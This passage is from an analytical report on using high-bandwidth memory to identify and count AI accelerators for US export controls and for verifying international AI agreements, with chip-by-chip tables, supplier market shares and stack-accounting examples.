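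This is a strong objection, especially for HBM. Until the packaging house has the order and the stacks, it can't be sure that a chip will receive memory, so an attestation is a promise about the future. BIS could instead require a statement of the planned design before shipment and a confirmation after packaging.

Some of the other objections concern chips that few people would mistake for AI accelerators:

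- Manufacturers often put several customers' prototypes on the same wafer to share the cost, usually making only a few hundred dies of each design. The association asked for an exemption, or at least one for up to 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per customer in each production run.
- Manufacturers make test chips to check their own processes and may send them out for packaging. The association wanted these exempted if they return to the manufacturer.
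- Designers add dummy transistors, which do no work, to make the layers of a chip more even during manufacture. The association asked BIS not to count them.

Whether dummy transistors count could decide a close case. If 10% of a chip's 32 billion transistors were dummies, it would have 28.8 billion working ones, which is under the limit. BIS includes "both active and passive" transistors in its instructions for counting from a layout file, but doesn't specify whether dummies are passive.

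### Measures based on total memory bandwidth

Since April 2025, the US government has also judged some finished chips by their memory bandwidth. That month, Nvidia told investors that it now needed a licence to export its H20 chip to China, even though the H20 had too little computing power for the TPP limits to apply. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips) or a combination of the two. The government didn't publish a numerical limit, but the H20 has a memory bandwidth of 4 TB/s.

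The January 2026 licensing rule (Federal Register, 2026) sets numerical limits for case-by-case review, a TPP of 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" of 6,500 GB/s. It names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so the limits appear to have been chosen to fall just above these figures.

Total DRAM bandwidth includes HBM, graphics memory and any other DRAM the chip reads directly. It generally excludes memory the chip reaches through its connections to other chips, and it also excludes SRAM. A company therefore can't lower its chip's figure by replacing HBM with equally fast graphics memory, but it could lower it by moving data into SRAM on the processor die.

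Rather than relying on the exporter to report the bandwidth, BIS requires an independent American laboratory to confirm the bandwidth, the TPP and the capacity of the DRAM inside the package before each shipment leaves the United States. The laboratory may test a sample of the chips, as long as it chooses the sample itself.

A 25% tariff on some AI chips uses the same definition of bandwidth. The President of the United States' *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) introduced it on January 15, 2026, the day the licensing rule took effect. It applies to chips, and products containing them, that fall within either of two narrow ranges:

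| | TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Chip that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First range | 14,000–17,500 | 4,500–5,000 | Nvidia H200 |
| Second range | 20,800–21,100 | 5,800–6,200 | AMD MI325X |

The H100 has the same TPP as the H200 but a bandwidth of only 3,350 GB/s, so the tariff doesn't apply to it. The tariff doesn't apply to the faster B200 either. Chips for large US data centres, research, start-ups and several other domestic uses are also exempt. The tariff therefore falls mainly on chips that pass through the United States on their way abroad. An H200 made in Taiwan has to enter the country for laboratory testing before Nvidia can export it to China under the January policy, and under the proclamation the duty can't be refunded when the chip leaves.

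The licensing rule and the tariff use bandwidth to sort AI chips into groups, not to distinguish them from other chips. The H20 requirement is closer to a test for AI chips because it covers any chip with enough bandwidth. Its 4 TB/s reference point can therefore serve as a fourth rule to compare with the three that use HBM.

### Four rules and twenty chips

The rules in this test are:

- the chip has HBM
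- the chip has HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, as in the 2023 warning sign
- the chip has HBM and at least 30 billion transistors, based on the 2025 limit
- the chip has a total DRAM bandwidth of at least 4 TB/s.

The third rule is a simplification, because the real presumption also covers large chips without HBM.

The list below has 13 AI accelerators and 7 other chips, and deliberately includes many difficult cases. Ironwood and the TPU v4 are Google accelerators from 2025 and 2020, Trainium2 is Amazon's, and the BR104 comes from the Chinese company Biren. Apple's M3 Ultra, a desktop computer processor, and Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a gaming card, are large chips without HBM. They test whether a rule would wrongly classify a chip as an AI accelerator just because it is large.

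Most figures come from the makers. A dash means that the transistor count can't affect the result because the chip has no HBM.

| Chip | AI accelerator? | Transistors (billions) | HBM? | Total DRAM bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | Yes | 336 | Yes | 19.2 |
| Nvidia B200 | Yes | 208 | Yes | 8.0 |
| Google Ironwood | Yes | Not disclosed | Yes | 7.4 |
| AMD MI325X | Yes | 153 | Yes | 6.0 |
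| Nvidia H200 | Yes | 80 | Yes | 4.8 |
| Nvidia H20 | Yes | Probably 80 | Yes | 4.0 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | Yes | Not disclosed | Yes | 2.9 |
| Google TPU v4 | Yes | 22 | Yes | 1.2 |
| Biren BR104 | Yes | About 38 (estimate) | Yes | 0.8 |
| Nvidia RTX Pro 6000, server version | Yes | 92 | No | 1.6 |
| Meta MTIA, second generation | Yes | – | No | 0.2 |
| Groq 3 LPU | Yes | – | No | 0 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | Yes | 4,000 | No | 0 |
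| NEC SX-Aurora, third generation | No | Not disclosed | Yes | 2.5 |
| AMD EPYC 9V64H | No | Over 50 (estimate) | Yes | 1.7 |
| Fujitsu A64FX | No | 9 | Yes | 1.0 |
| AMD Versal HBM (FPGA) | No | Not disclosed | Yes | 0.8 |
| Juniper Express 5, largest version | No | 118 | Yes | Not disclosed, probably below 2 |
| Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090 | No | 92 | No | 1.8 |
| Apple M3 Ultra | No | 184 | No | 0.8 |

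Two of the transistor counts are estimates. The BR104 is essentially half of a larger Biren chip with 77 billion transistors. AMD's EPYC processor has twelve CPU dies of about 6.5 billion transistors each, so it exceeds 50 billion even without counting its other dies.

The next table lists each rule's mistakes, using short names. A chip is unclear if the result depends on an undisclosed transistor count.

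| Rule | False positives | False negatives | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any HBM | SX-Aurora, EPYC, A64FX, Versal HBM, Express 5 | RTX Pro 6000, MTIA, LPU, WSE-3 | None |
| HBM and more than 50 billion transistors | EPYC, Express 5 | RTX Pro 6000, MTIA, LPU, WSE-3, TPU v4, BR104 | Ironwood, Trainium2, SX-Aurora, Versal HBM |
| HBM and at least 30 billion transistors | EPYC, Express 5 | RTX Pro 6000, MTIA, LPU, WSE-3, TPU v4 | Ironwood, Trainium2, SX-Aurora, Versal HBM |
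| At least 4 TB/s | None | RTX Pro 6000, MTIA, LPU, WSE-3, TPU v4, BR104, Trainium2 | None |

If the test requires a minimum number of transistors as well as HBM, the A64FX is the only false positive it certainly excludes. Juniper's router chip has more transistors than the H200, so any minimum low enough to include the H200 would also include the router chip.

Two AI accelerators with HBM also fall below the 50 billion limit. The BR104 shows why BIS lowered it. Biren gave the chip's speed as 512 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which is a TPP of about 8,200, far above the level at which chips are controlled.

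Even a threshold of 30 billion transistors is too high to catch the TPU v4. The chip can do 275 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 4,400, and its die is smaller than 600 square millimetres. That gives it a performance density of at least 7.3, which puts it in 3A090.a. The quick counting method would probably overestimate its transistors and put it over 30 billion, but it would pass on an exact count from the layout file. Google is an approved designer and could report the chip's real performance, but an unknown company with a similar design might prefer to have its transistors counted.

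HBM is useful in these rules mainly because requiring it excludes large consumer chips. A rule based only on having at least 30 billion transistors would cover the RTX Pro 6000 and the WSE-3, but it would also cover the M3 Ultra, the RTX 5090, and many other processors for computers and games.

The bandwidth rule has no false positives on this list, but it misses more than half of the accelerators. Lowering the threshold enough to include the server version of the RTX Pro 6000, an AI accelerator, would also include the RTX 5090, a gaming card with slightly more bandwidth.

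No threshold can catch the LPU or the WSE-3 either, because their bandwidth comes from SRAM. The rule could count SRAM too, but nearly every large processor has some for its cache, so SRAM would need a separate, much higher threshold.

Bandwidth is also harder to check than the presence of HBM. An X-ray can reveal a stack but not how fast the processor reads from it, so an inspector has to run the chip or trust its datasheet. A company could reduce the bandwidth on purpose. The H200 has six stacks that provide 0.8 TB/s each, so disabling two would lower its bandwidth to 3.2 TB/s. The modified chip would fall below a limit of 4 TB/s, and the buyer might be able to reverse the change later.

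### Precision and recall by chip model

Precision and recall are two standard measures of how well a test works. Precision is the share of flagged chips that are AI accelerators. Recall is the share of all AI accelerators that the test flags.

precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

The rule "any HBM" flags 14 models, nine of which are AI accelerators, so its precision is 9 ÷ 14, or 64%. The list includes 13 accelerators in total, so the rule's recall is 9 ÷ 13, or 69%.

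The table gives the results for all four rules, plus two lower bandwidth thresholds. The ranges cover every possible result for the undisclosed figures.

| Rule | True positives | False positives | False negatives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any HBM | 9 | 5 | 4 | 64% | 69% |
| HBM and more than 50 billion transistors | 5–7 | 2–4 | 6–8 | 56–78% | 38–54% |
| HBM and at least 30 billion transistors | 6–8 | 2–4 | 5–7 | 60–80% | 46–62% |
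| At least 4 TB/s | 6 | 0 | 7 | 100% | 46% |
| At least 2 TB/s | 7 | 1 | 6 | 88% | 54% |
| At least 1 TB/s | 9 | 4–5 | 4 | 64–69% | 69% |

Recall for the two transistor rules is probably at the top of its range. Ironwood does more than twice as many 8-bit operations per second as the H200, so it almost certainly has more than 50 billion transistors. Trainium2 has about two-thirds of the H200's 16-bit speed, which would suggest roughly 54 billion transistors.

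Lowering the bandwidth threshold finds more accelerators but also flags more chips that aren't accelerators. At 1 TB/s, the rule performs about as well as checking for HBM, but it makes different mistakes. Unlike the HBM test, it catches the RTX Pro 6000 and misses the BR104.

These percentages depend heavily on which chips are on the list. Adding ten more Nvidia GPUs with HBM would raise the precision of "any HBM" from 64% to 79%. With only 13 accelerators on the list, each one changes recall by about 8 percentage points. The list can show what kinds of mistakes each rule makes, but not how often an inspector would encounter them.

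The results would also differ if the goal were to find chips that need an export licence. The H20 counts as a success here because it is an AI accelerator, but it would have been a false alarm for a manufacturer checking whether a chip was in 3A090.a, since its TPP was below the limits.

### Precision weighted by HBM volume

Counting models gives the A64FX as much weight as Rubin, even though Nvidia makes far more Rubin GPUs. An inspector in a packaging plant sees individual stacks and chips, so it makes more sense to weight each model by its volume:

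weighted precision = HBM in AI accelerators ÷ all HBM attached to chips

On this measure, the rule "any HBM" does much better. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 90% of HBM by value in 2025. If the rest had all gone into chips that weren't AI accelerators, weighted precision would have been about 90%. But much of it probably went into other companies' AI chips. If clearly non-AI chips used 3% of HBM, weighted precision would have been 97%.

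Weighting by stacks improves precision because AI accelerators use far more of them than the non-AI models with HBM do. Rubin GPUs use at least 576,000 stacks a month, or about 6.9 million a year. If each of the five non-AI models with HBM on the list used 50,000 stacks a year, an invented figure that is probably too high for most of them, they would use 250,000 in total. Rubin alone would then raise weighted precision to about 97%, even if no other AI accelerator used any HBM.

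Precision would be lower for an inspector who counted chips instead of stacks, because non-AI chips tend to have fewer stacks each. If the 250,000 stacks went into chips with two stacks each, there would be 125,000 of these chips, compared with 864,000 Rubin GPUs, and precision would be 87%.

Precision can also vary a lot between factories. It would be 100% at a plant that packages only Rubin GPUs, but could be close to zero at one that specialises in router chips. An inspector who finds HBM at an unfamiliar plant therefore shouldn't assume a 97% chance that it is for AI.

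### Why HBM data cannot reveal recall

HBM data can't show how many AI accelerators lack HBM, and recall depends on that number. Suppose memory makers' records show enough HBM for one million accelerators in one year. Those records would be the same whether the world made no other accelerators that year, which would make recall 100%, or made another million without HBM, which would make it 50%.

Estimating recall therefore requires other data, such as chip sales or factory output. For example, if all the mid-range and low-end products in TrendForce's 2026 forecast for Nvidia lacked HBM and counted as AI accelerators, recall for Nvidia would be at most 68% by number of chips.

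Recall would probably be over 90% if chips are weighted by computing power, because the cheaper chips are slower. It would probably be higher still for chips used to train frontier models. Anyone who quotes a recall figure has to say which of these it measures.

Sales figures cover only the chips that companies report or analysts discover. An inspector looking for hidden production would need data from the factories that make processor dies. In 2025, about 3.4 million of the world's 3.8 million leading-edge wafers went to products other than the four large designers' accelerators. If 1% of those wafers, or 34,000, had secretly held accelerators without HBM, they could have produced about two million chips, at around 60 large dies per wafer, and none of those chips would have appeared in HBM records.

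## The three suppliers and counting accelerators from memory shipments

Three companies make nearly all the world's HBM, so HBM records could help count the accelerators that use it, though they can't reveal those that don't. An inspector would need to know how many stacks the companies made, where the stacks went and how many each chip carries. Dividing the stacks used in accelerators by the stacks per chip would then give the number of accelerators, but small errors in any of these figures can change the count by hundreds of thousands.

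### Who makes HBM and where

SK Hynix and Samsung are Korean, and Micron is American. The table shows their estimated shares of HBM revenue in the first half of 2026, from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026).

| Maker | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 58% | 50% |
| Samsung | 21% | 33% |
| Micron | 21% | 18% |

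(The second column adds up to 101%, presumably because of rounding.)

Counterpoint thinks Samsung could overtake SK Hynix as the largest HBM supplier in 2027 and cites customers' good response to Samsung's HBM4, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). HBM4 probably doesn't explain all of Samsung's gain in the second quarter, since most HBM revenue still came from HBM3E.

SK Hynix makes its HBM mainly in the Korean cities of Icheon and Cheongju. Samsung makes memory dies in Pyeongtaek and Hwaseong and does much of its stacking in Cheonan. Micron makes most of its HBM dies in Japan and Taiwan and assembles the stacks mainly in Taiwan. SK Hynix is adding an assembly plant in Indiana, and Micron is adding one in Singapore. An inspector would have only a few sites to visit, but would need permission from Korea, Japan and Taiwan, and later from the United States and Singapore.

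### How concentrated the market is

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of all the companies' market shares:

index = (share of company 1)² + (share of company 2)² + …

With shares in percent, a monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of 100 equal-sized companies scores 100. Squaring gives large companies more weight. US competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800.

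Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses Counterpoint's 2025 market shares to calculate a concentration index of 4,174 for HBM. The largest company had about 57% of the market. Shares of 57%, 22% and 21% would produce exactly this index, since the squares of these shares add up to 4,174 (3,249 + 484 + 441). A market of about 2.4 equal-sized companies would be equally concentrated (10,000 / 4,174).

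The shares for the second quarter of 2026 give an index of about 3,900, equivalent to 2.6 equal-sized companies. The market became less concentrated because Samsung caught up with SK Hynix. No new supplier entered, and with only three companies the index can't fall below 3,333. The DRAM market as a whole is less concentrated, with an index of about 2,800. In the third quarter, Samsung had 38% of all DRAM revenue, SK Hynix 29%, Micron 21% and China's CXMT 9%.

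Akimitsu puts the index for TSMC's type of advanced packaging at 8,100, almost twice the figure for HBM, because TSMC has about 90% of that market. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced processors, so the index for that market is 10,000.

The index is a poor measure of whether a count of stacks would be complete. If a new producer took 2% of HBM sales from the other three in proportion to their market shares, the index would fall by only about 4%. But if that producer refused inspections, the inspector would miss every stack it made.

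### CXMT and the difficulty of making HBM

CXMT is the most likely fourth producer. It had started making HBM3E in small quantities by August 2026, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. In October, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported that the company had sent samples to several Chinese AI chip designers and planned limited production within two months. The August output was therefore probably for samples and testing.

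About 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E meets its specifications, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix, according to two people Reuters interviewed. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3.

Stacking makes high yields hard to reach because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer of an eight-die stack has a 96% chance of being good, about 72% of the stacks will work. At 84% per layer, about 25% will. If the reported yields are for finished eight-die stacks, CXMT could be only about 12 percentage points behind SK Hynix on each layer, and a modest improvement per layer could then raise CXMT's output a lot.

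US controls on chipmaking tools also hold CXMT back, and the established makers continue to develop newer memory. Samsung had sent customers samples of HBM4E, the generation after HBM4, by July 2026.

Money is less of a problem for CXMT than it was. The company made a profit of 54.4 billion yuan (about $8 billion) in the third quarter of 2026 and raised 66.6 billion yuan by selling shares in July (Chen 2026, *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?*). Morgan Stanley estimates that CXMT could process 500,000 wafers a month by 2028, or roughly 15% of the world's DRAM capacity.

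Even a small part of that capacity could produce a lot of HBM. Suppose CXMT used 5% of it, or 25,000 wafers a month, for HBM. A wafer has room for about 500 dies of 121 square millimetres, enough for about 62 stacks of eight. The table shows the yearly output at CXMT's current yield and at SK Hynix's, assuming that these yields cover all losses and that CXMT can get enough base dies.

| Yield | Stacks per year | AI chips with eight stacks each |
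|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.7 million | 590,000 |
| 70% | 13 million | 1.6 million |

The 5% figure is invented, and CXMT's output is still far below this level. But Chinese AI companies are so short of HBM that CXMT is going ahead with production despite its low yield. Its stacks will probably cost more than foreign ones, but Chinese companies already pay several times the normal price for HBM from unofficial channels.

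### Huawei's undisclosed source

Huawei's own HBM, which Downing reports is already shipping, is a more immediate problem for a count of stacks. The memory could come from several places, and they would affect a count differently:

- **Old stock or smuggled stacks.** If one of the three established makers produced the memory, its production records already include it. The world total would be right, but the inspector would not know that Huawei had the stacks.
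- **Foreign dies stacked in China.** The established makers' records would include the dies, but not as HBM.
- **Undisclosed Chinese production.** The established makers' records would not include the memory at all, so the world total would be too low.

A count that covered only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would give a useful minimum for the number of stacks in the world, but not the maximum, which matters more to a government worried about hidden accelerators. To set a maximum, inspectors would need access to CXMT and to whoever supplies Huawei, or would have to estimate those suppliers' output from indirect evidence such as wafer purchases and equipment.

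### Counting step by step

Every stack that a memory maker produces has to end up somewhere. For any period, the following should hold:

stacks produced = stacks in finished AI chips + stacks lost in packaging + increase in stock + stacks sold for other uses

An inspector can measure everything except the stacks in finished AI chips and then solve for that number. Here is an example with round, invented figures:

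1. The memory makers report that they produced 100 million stacks in a year.
2. Makers of router chips, FPGAs and other non-AI products bought 3 million of them.
3. The stock held by memory makers, chip designers and packaging plants grew by 5 million.
4. The other 92 million stacks went into packages for AI accelerators. With a packaging yield of 97%, about 2.8 million were lost, leaving 89.2 million in working chips.
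5. If every chip has eight stacks, there are about 11.2 million new accelerators.

A wrong inventory figure can cause a large error in the accelerator count. If inventory had grown by 10 million stacks instead of 5 million, the estimate would be about 600,000 accelerators lower. Company accounts are little help because they report inventory in dollars and combine HBM with other parts. For example, AMD's raw materials inventory grew from about $350 million to $909 million during 2025, according to Epoch AI, but AMD doesn't publish how much of this was HBM.

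Timing can also make stacks appear to be missing. The usual delay between attaching HBM and shipping the finished chip is about eight weeks, though Epoch AI allows for up to 16. If HBM production grows by 70% a year, it rises by about 8.5% in eight weeks. Chips leaving the packaging plants in a given week would then contain about 8% fewer stacks than the memory makers ship that week, even if nobody diverted any. With a delay of 16 weeks, the gap would be about 15%. An inspector therefore has to count the unfinished packages at each plant instead of just comparing deliveries with finished chips.

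Nuclear inspectors do similar accounting for plutonium, which plants often handle as a liquid, so every measurement has some error. A plant that processes 8 tonnes a year with a 1% error could lose track of 80 kilograms, enough for several bombs. Memory stacks are easier to account for because they are separate objects with serial numbers. In principle, an inspector could count them without error, but only with access to every site that handles them.

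### How many accelerators a number of stacks represents

The last step, dividing by the number of stacks per chip, is reliable only if the inspector knows which chips received the stacks. Nvidia's B300 and Huawei's Ascend 910C both have eight, while Amazon's Trainium2 has four. The table shows how many of each chip could be supplied with the memory needed for one million B300s, measured in stacks, in gigabytes and by bandwidth.

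| | Nvidia B300 | Amazon Trainium2 | Huawei Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacks per chip | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Capacity per chip (GB) | 288 | 96 | 128 |
| Bandwidth per chip (TB/s) | 8 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Chips from 8 million stacks | 1 million | 2 million | 1 million |
| Chips from 288 million GB | 1 million | 3 million | 2.25 million |
| Chips from 8 million TB/s | 1 million | 2.8 million | 2.5 million |

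The same memory could supply between one million and three million accelerators, depending on the chip and the measure. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Amazon received 210,000 Trainium2 chips in the first quarter of 2025, and 250,000, 290,000 and 335,000 in the next three quarters. Those 1,085,000 chips have about 4.3 million stacks. An inspector who assumed that the stacks had gone into B300s would count only about 540,000 chips.

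Counting stacks gives the narrowest range of chip numbers in this example, but the worst estimate of computing power. The next table shows how many H200s would match the 16-bit arithmetic speed of the chips in the first table. The conversion assumes about 2,250 trillion operations per second for the B300, 670 trillion for Trainium2 and 780 trillion for the 910C.

| Memory supplied | If used in B300s | If used in Trainium2s | If used in 910Cs |
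|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million stacks | 2.3 million H200s | 1.4 million H200s | 0.8 million H200s |
| 288 million GB | 2.3 million H200s | 2.0 million H200s | 1.8 million H200s |
| 8 million TB/s | 2.3 million H200s | 1.9 million H200s | 2.0 million H200s |

Eight million stacks provide nearly three times as much computing power in B300s as in 910Cs. For the same total memory capacity or bandwidth, the difference is less than 30%. This makes sense because designers give faster processors more and faster memory, roughly in proportion to their arithmetic speed. An inspector who wants to know total computing power, not the number of chips, should therefore record the capacity and speed of each stack.

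Nvidia's H20 is an exception because it has fast memory but slow arithmetic. Eight million TB/s of memory bandwidth would be enough for two million H20s, which together would have the computing power of only about 300,000 H200s.

An inspector could narrow the range by checking the type of stack. The B300 needs 36 GB stacks of HBM3E, while the 910C can use older 16 GB stacks. Orders and delivery records would narrow it further. The count matters most when the buyer is unknown or dishonest, but that is also when it is most uncertain.

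### Samsung's December 2024 shipments to China

Samsung reportedly shipped about 7 million stacks to China in December 2024, shortly before the US control on HBM took effect, and their final use is uncertain.

The estimate of 7 million stacks fits Epoch AI's estimate that the shipments were worth $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion. Together they imply a price of $186 to $243 per stack. If each stack held 16 GB, that is about $12 to $15 per gigabyte, which is plausible for HBM at the time. The two estimates may partly rely on the same information, though, so their agreement doesn't prove that either is right.

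Huawei's 910C combines two of its 910B processors, which have four stacks each. The 7 million stacks would be enough for 1.75 million 910Bs or 875,000 910Cs. Either total would have about as much computing power as 690,000 H200s, because a 910B has half the computing power of a 910C.

These figures are upper limits because they assume that every stack ended up in a working Huawei chip. If the packaging plants lost 10% of the stacks, and another 20% stayed in storage or went to other companies, the remaining memory would be enough for about 630,000 910Cs:

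7 million × 0.8 × 0.9 ÷ 8 = 630,000

The loss rates are invented, but they show that even a precise figure for memory shipments leaves the number of accelerators very uncertain. Huawei also needed enough processor dies to use the memory. If it had too few, the surplus stacks would have stayed in storage until it got more dies.

By September 2026, Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers had raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50%, partly because of memory costs, according to Reuters. This suggests that Chinese companies had used most of their stockpiled HBM by then, or that whoever still had it was not sharing it.

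### How many accelerators a small error could hide

How many accelerators false reports of packaging losses could hide depends on how many stacks the world makes.

TrendForce forecast growth of more than 70% in 2026. If the average stack holds as much memory as in 2025, that would raise output from roughly 80–120 million stacks to about 140–200 million. The table uses 170 million and assumes that all of them go to packaging plants.

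| Error in reported losses | Stacks hidden per year | If used in B300s | If used in Trainium2s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of stacks | 1.7 million | 212,500 chips | 425,000 chips |
| 2% of stacks | 3.4 million | 425,000 chips | 850,000 chips |

At 40% of their peak speed, 212,500 B300s would need about 29 hours to do as much computation as was used to train GPT-4. Even a 1% error could therefore leave out enough chips for a very large AI project.

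Without access to the plants, the error would probably be larger. If Epoch AI's range of 95–99% for CoWoS-S yields applied to all HBM, the uncertainty would be 4% of the stacks, or 6.8 million a year, which is enough for 850,000 B300s.

However, it would be hard to hide this many chips through false reports. A worldwide error of 1% would require small lies at every plant or big ones at a few. If a single plant packaged a tenth of the world's stacks, it would have to hide 10% of its own supply to reach 1.7 million. A sudden drop in its reported yield from 98% to 88% would attract attention.

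Counting processor dies as well would not expose a false report of scrapped packages, because each package contains both a processor and memory, and the report would account for both. The inspector could count the scrapped packages and use the stacks' serial numbers to check that none of the stacks reported as scrapped turned up in a working chip.

### Proposals that rely on the supply chain

Some researchers want governments to track AI chips from the factory onwards as part of an international agreement on AI. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that this is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. A developer could spread its training over many small sites, which are hard to find, but the chips would all come from the same few factories.

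Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, have written a full draft agreement. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that would:

- ban training that uses more than 10²⁴ operations
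- monitor training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations
- locate existing AI chips and track new ones
- ban groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities.

At 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to do 10²⁴ operations, while the 212,500 B300s that could go unnoticed within a 1% error would need less than an hour and a half. Sixteen H100s have about as much computing power as seven B300s, which together contain 56 stacks. No inspector could find 56 missing stacks among 170 million by comparing yearly totals. Totals can show whether someone has diverted chips on a large scale, but to enforce the 16-chip limit, the coalition would have to track individual chips.

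The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book on the same threat, has notes on a similar draft treaty. The notes list large HBM capacity and circuits specialised for matrix multiplication among the features that identify current AI chips. They suggest monitoring HBM production, processor die manufacturing, and later steps such as packaging, testing and server assembly. They also acknowledge that chip designs will change.

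According to the notes, AI chips are easy to tell apart from other products made in the same factories, such as phone chips. This is largely true of chips with HBM, but the notes don't cover accelerators without it, such as Groq's LPUs. Monitoring processor manufacturing as well would help close that gap.

The same notes recommend stricter limits on selling chipmaking equipment than on selling AI chips, because a chip is useful for a few years while a factory can keep making chips for much longer. A country could join the treaty, build up its own production and then withdraw. The same risk applies to HBM, since a country with its own memory maker would no longer depend on the three established ones.

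Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for verifying agreements on AI. Six include tracking chip production, and three include inspections of chip factories. The paper divides verification into three tasks:

- making sure that monitored chips aren't used to break the agreement
- making sure that all new chips enter monitored facilities
- finding existing chips that their owners have hidden.

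Koopmanschap and Barten's plan for new chips relies on there being few suppliers, including the three HBM makers. They propose tracking every AI accelerator from manufacture to installation, refusing most transfers outside the monitored system, and stopping production at any factory inspectors can't track. They expect this to work with today's supply chain because governments could halt production at the few factories if tracking failed. *If Anyone Builds It* likewise proposes a ban on making new AI chips as a fallback, though inspectors would still have to check that factories were complying.

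The supply chain is already becoming less concentrated than these proposals assume. CXMT has begun to make HBM3E, and Intel's packaging is starting to compete with TSMC's. Inspectors could monitor four HBM makers almost as easily as three, but the proposals would be much weaker if the fourth maker's government refused to take part.

### Reconstructing past production from factory records

Tracking new chips doesn't show how many already exist, but factory records could fill part of that gap. Cankaya argues in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that TSMC almost certainly has a list of every AI processor die it has made in recent years. This is inferred from normal industry practice, but the inference is strong because chipmakers need such records to trace defects.

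Many dies carry an electronic chip ID, which typically records the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on it. The factory writes the ID by permanently changing fuses in the silicon. An inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the package. Someone could corrupt the ID by changing more fuses, but couldn't easily replace it with another valid one.

An employee or a government could still alter TSMC's list. Cankaya proposes a way to make any change detectable without publishing the list:

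1. TSMC runs each chip's record through a hash function, which turns it into a short code. Even a tiny change to the record would produce a completely different code.
2. It combines the codes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until only one code is left.
3. It publishes the final code and updates it whenever it adds a batch of chips.

If anyone later changed or deleted a record, the list would no longer produce the published code. TSMC could also prove that a particular chip was on the list by revealing that chip's record and a few intermediate codes, about 27 for a list of 100 million chips. TSMC should add a secret random number to each record before hashing it, because outsiders might otherwise guess chip IDs and check whether they were on the list.

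Memory makers could do the same with the serial numbers in HBM stacks. If packaging plants also recorded which stacks they attached to which processor, an inspector who found an accelerator could trace both its processor and its memory. Anyone hiding a chip would then have to falsify the records of the processor maker, the memory maker and the packaging plant so that they still matched.

A published code proves that a list hasn't changed since publication, but not that the list was complete. Cankaya considers it far-fetched that a factory secretly made unrecorded chips before governments had a reason to want them. That is reasonable for older chips but less so for future ones, since an agreement would create a reason to keep chips off the list.

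Inspectors could test the list by sampling chips in monitored data centres. If 1% of those chips were missing from the list, a random sample of 300 would include at least one unlisted chip about 95% of the time. This would not work for chips in a secret data centre, because inspectors couldn't sample them.

### Confidentiality, cooperation and existing chips

Memory makers have good commercial reasons to keep their shipment and yield records private. Shipments show how much each customer buys and can reveal a new product before its launch, and yields show how well a factory works. Reuters had to rely on anonymous sources for the yields of both CXMT and SK Hynix.

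With only three suppliers, publishing totals alone would not fully protect each company's figures. If an inspector published world HBM output, each maker could subtract its own and learn the combined output of the other two. The detailed figures would have to stay with an inspectorate that all the companies trusted. Hashing would help because companies could commit to their records now and reveal them only during an investigation.

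Getting governments to cooperate could be harder. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility and leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that monitoring may be politically difficult because inspectors need so much access. They note that concentrating AI chips in fewer countries, for example through export controls, would reduce the number of governments that have to agree.

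Export controls may increase Chinese production of HBM, because by restricting sales to China, the United States gave Chinese companies a strong reason to develop their own. Laila Khawaja, an analyst at Gavekal Technologies, expects the Chinese and non-Chinese memory industries to develop separate supply chains and technologies, according to Chen. An agreement led by the United States and China could include CXMT, but China would have to open a company it regards as strategically important to foreign inspectors. Korea, home to the two largest HBM makers, and Taiwan, whose political status China disputes, would also have to take part.

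Existing chips leave a larger gap than errors in counting new production. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Those 4.5 million chips are about ten times the number of B300s that a 2% packaging error could hide in a year.

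Knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is, either. The data centres Epoch AI has identified contain only about 15% of the 20.2 million chips, though it looked only for large sites. Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

Factory records would show how many chips inspectors still had to find, but not where those chips were. This problem should shrink over time if an agreement keeps new chips under control, because today's accelerators will wear out or become too slow to be useful. Until then, even a perfect count of new HBM stacks would leave out millions of existing chips.
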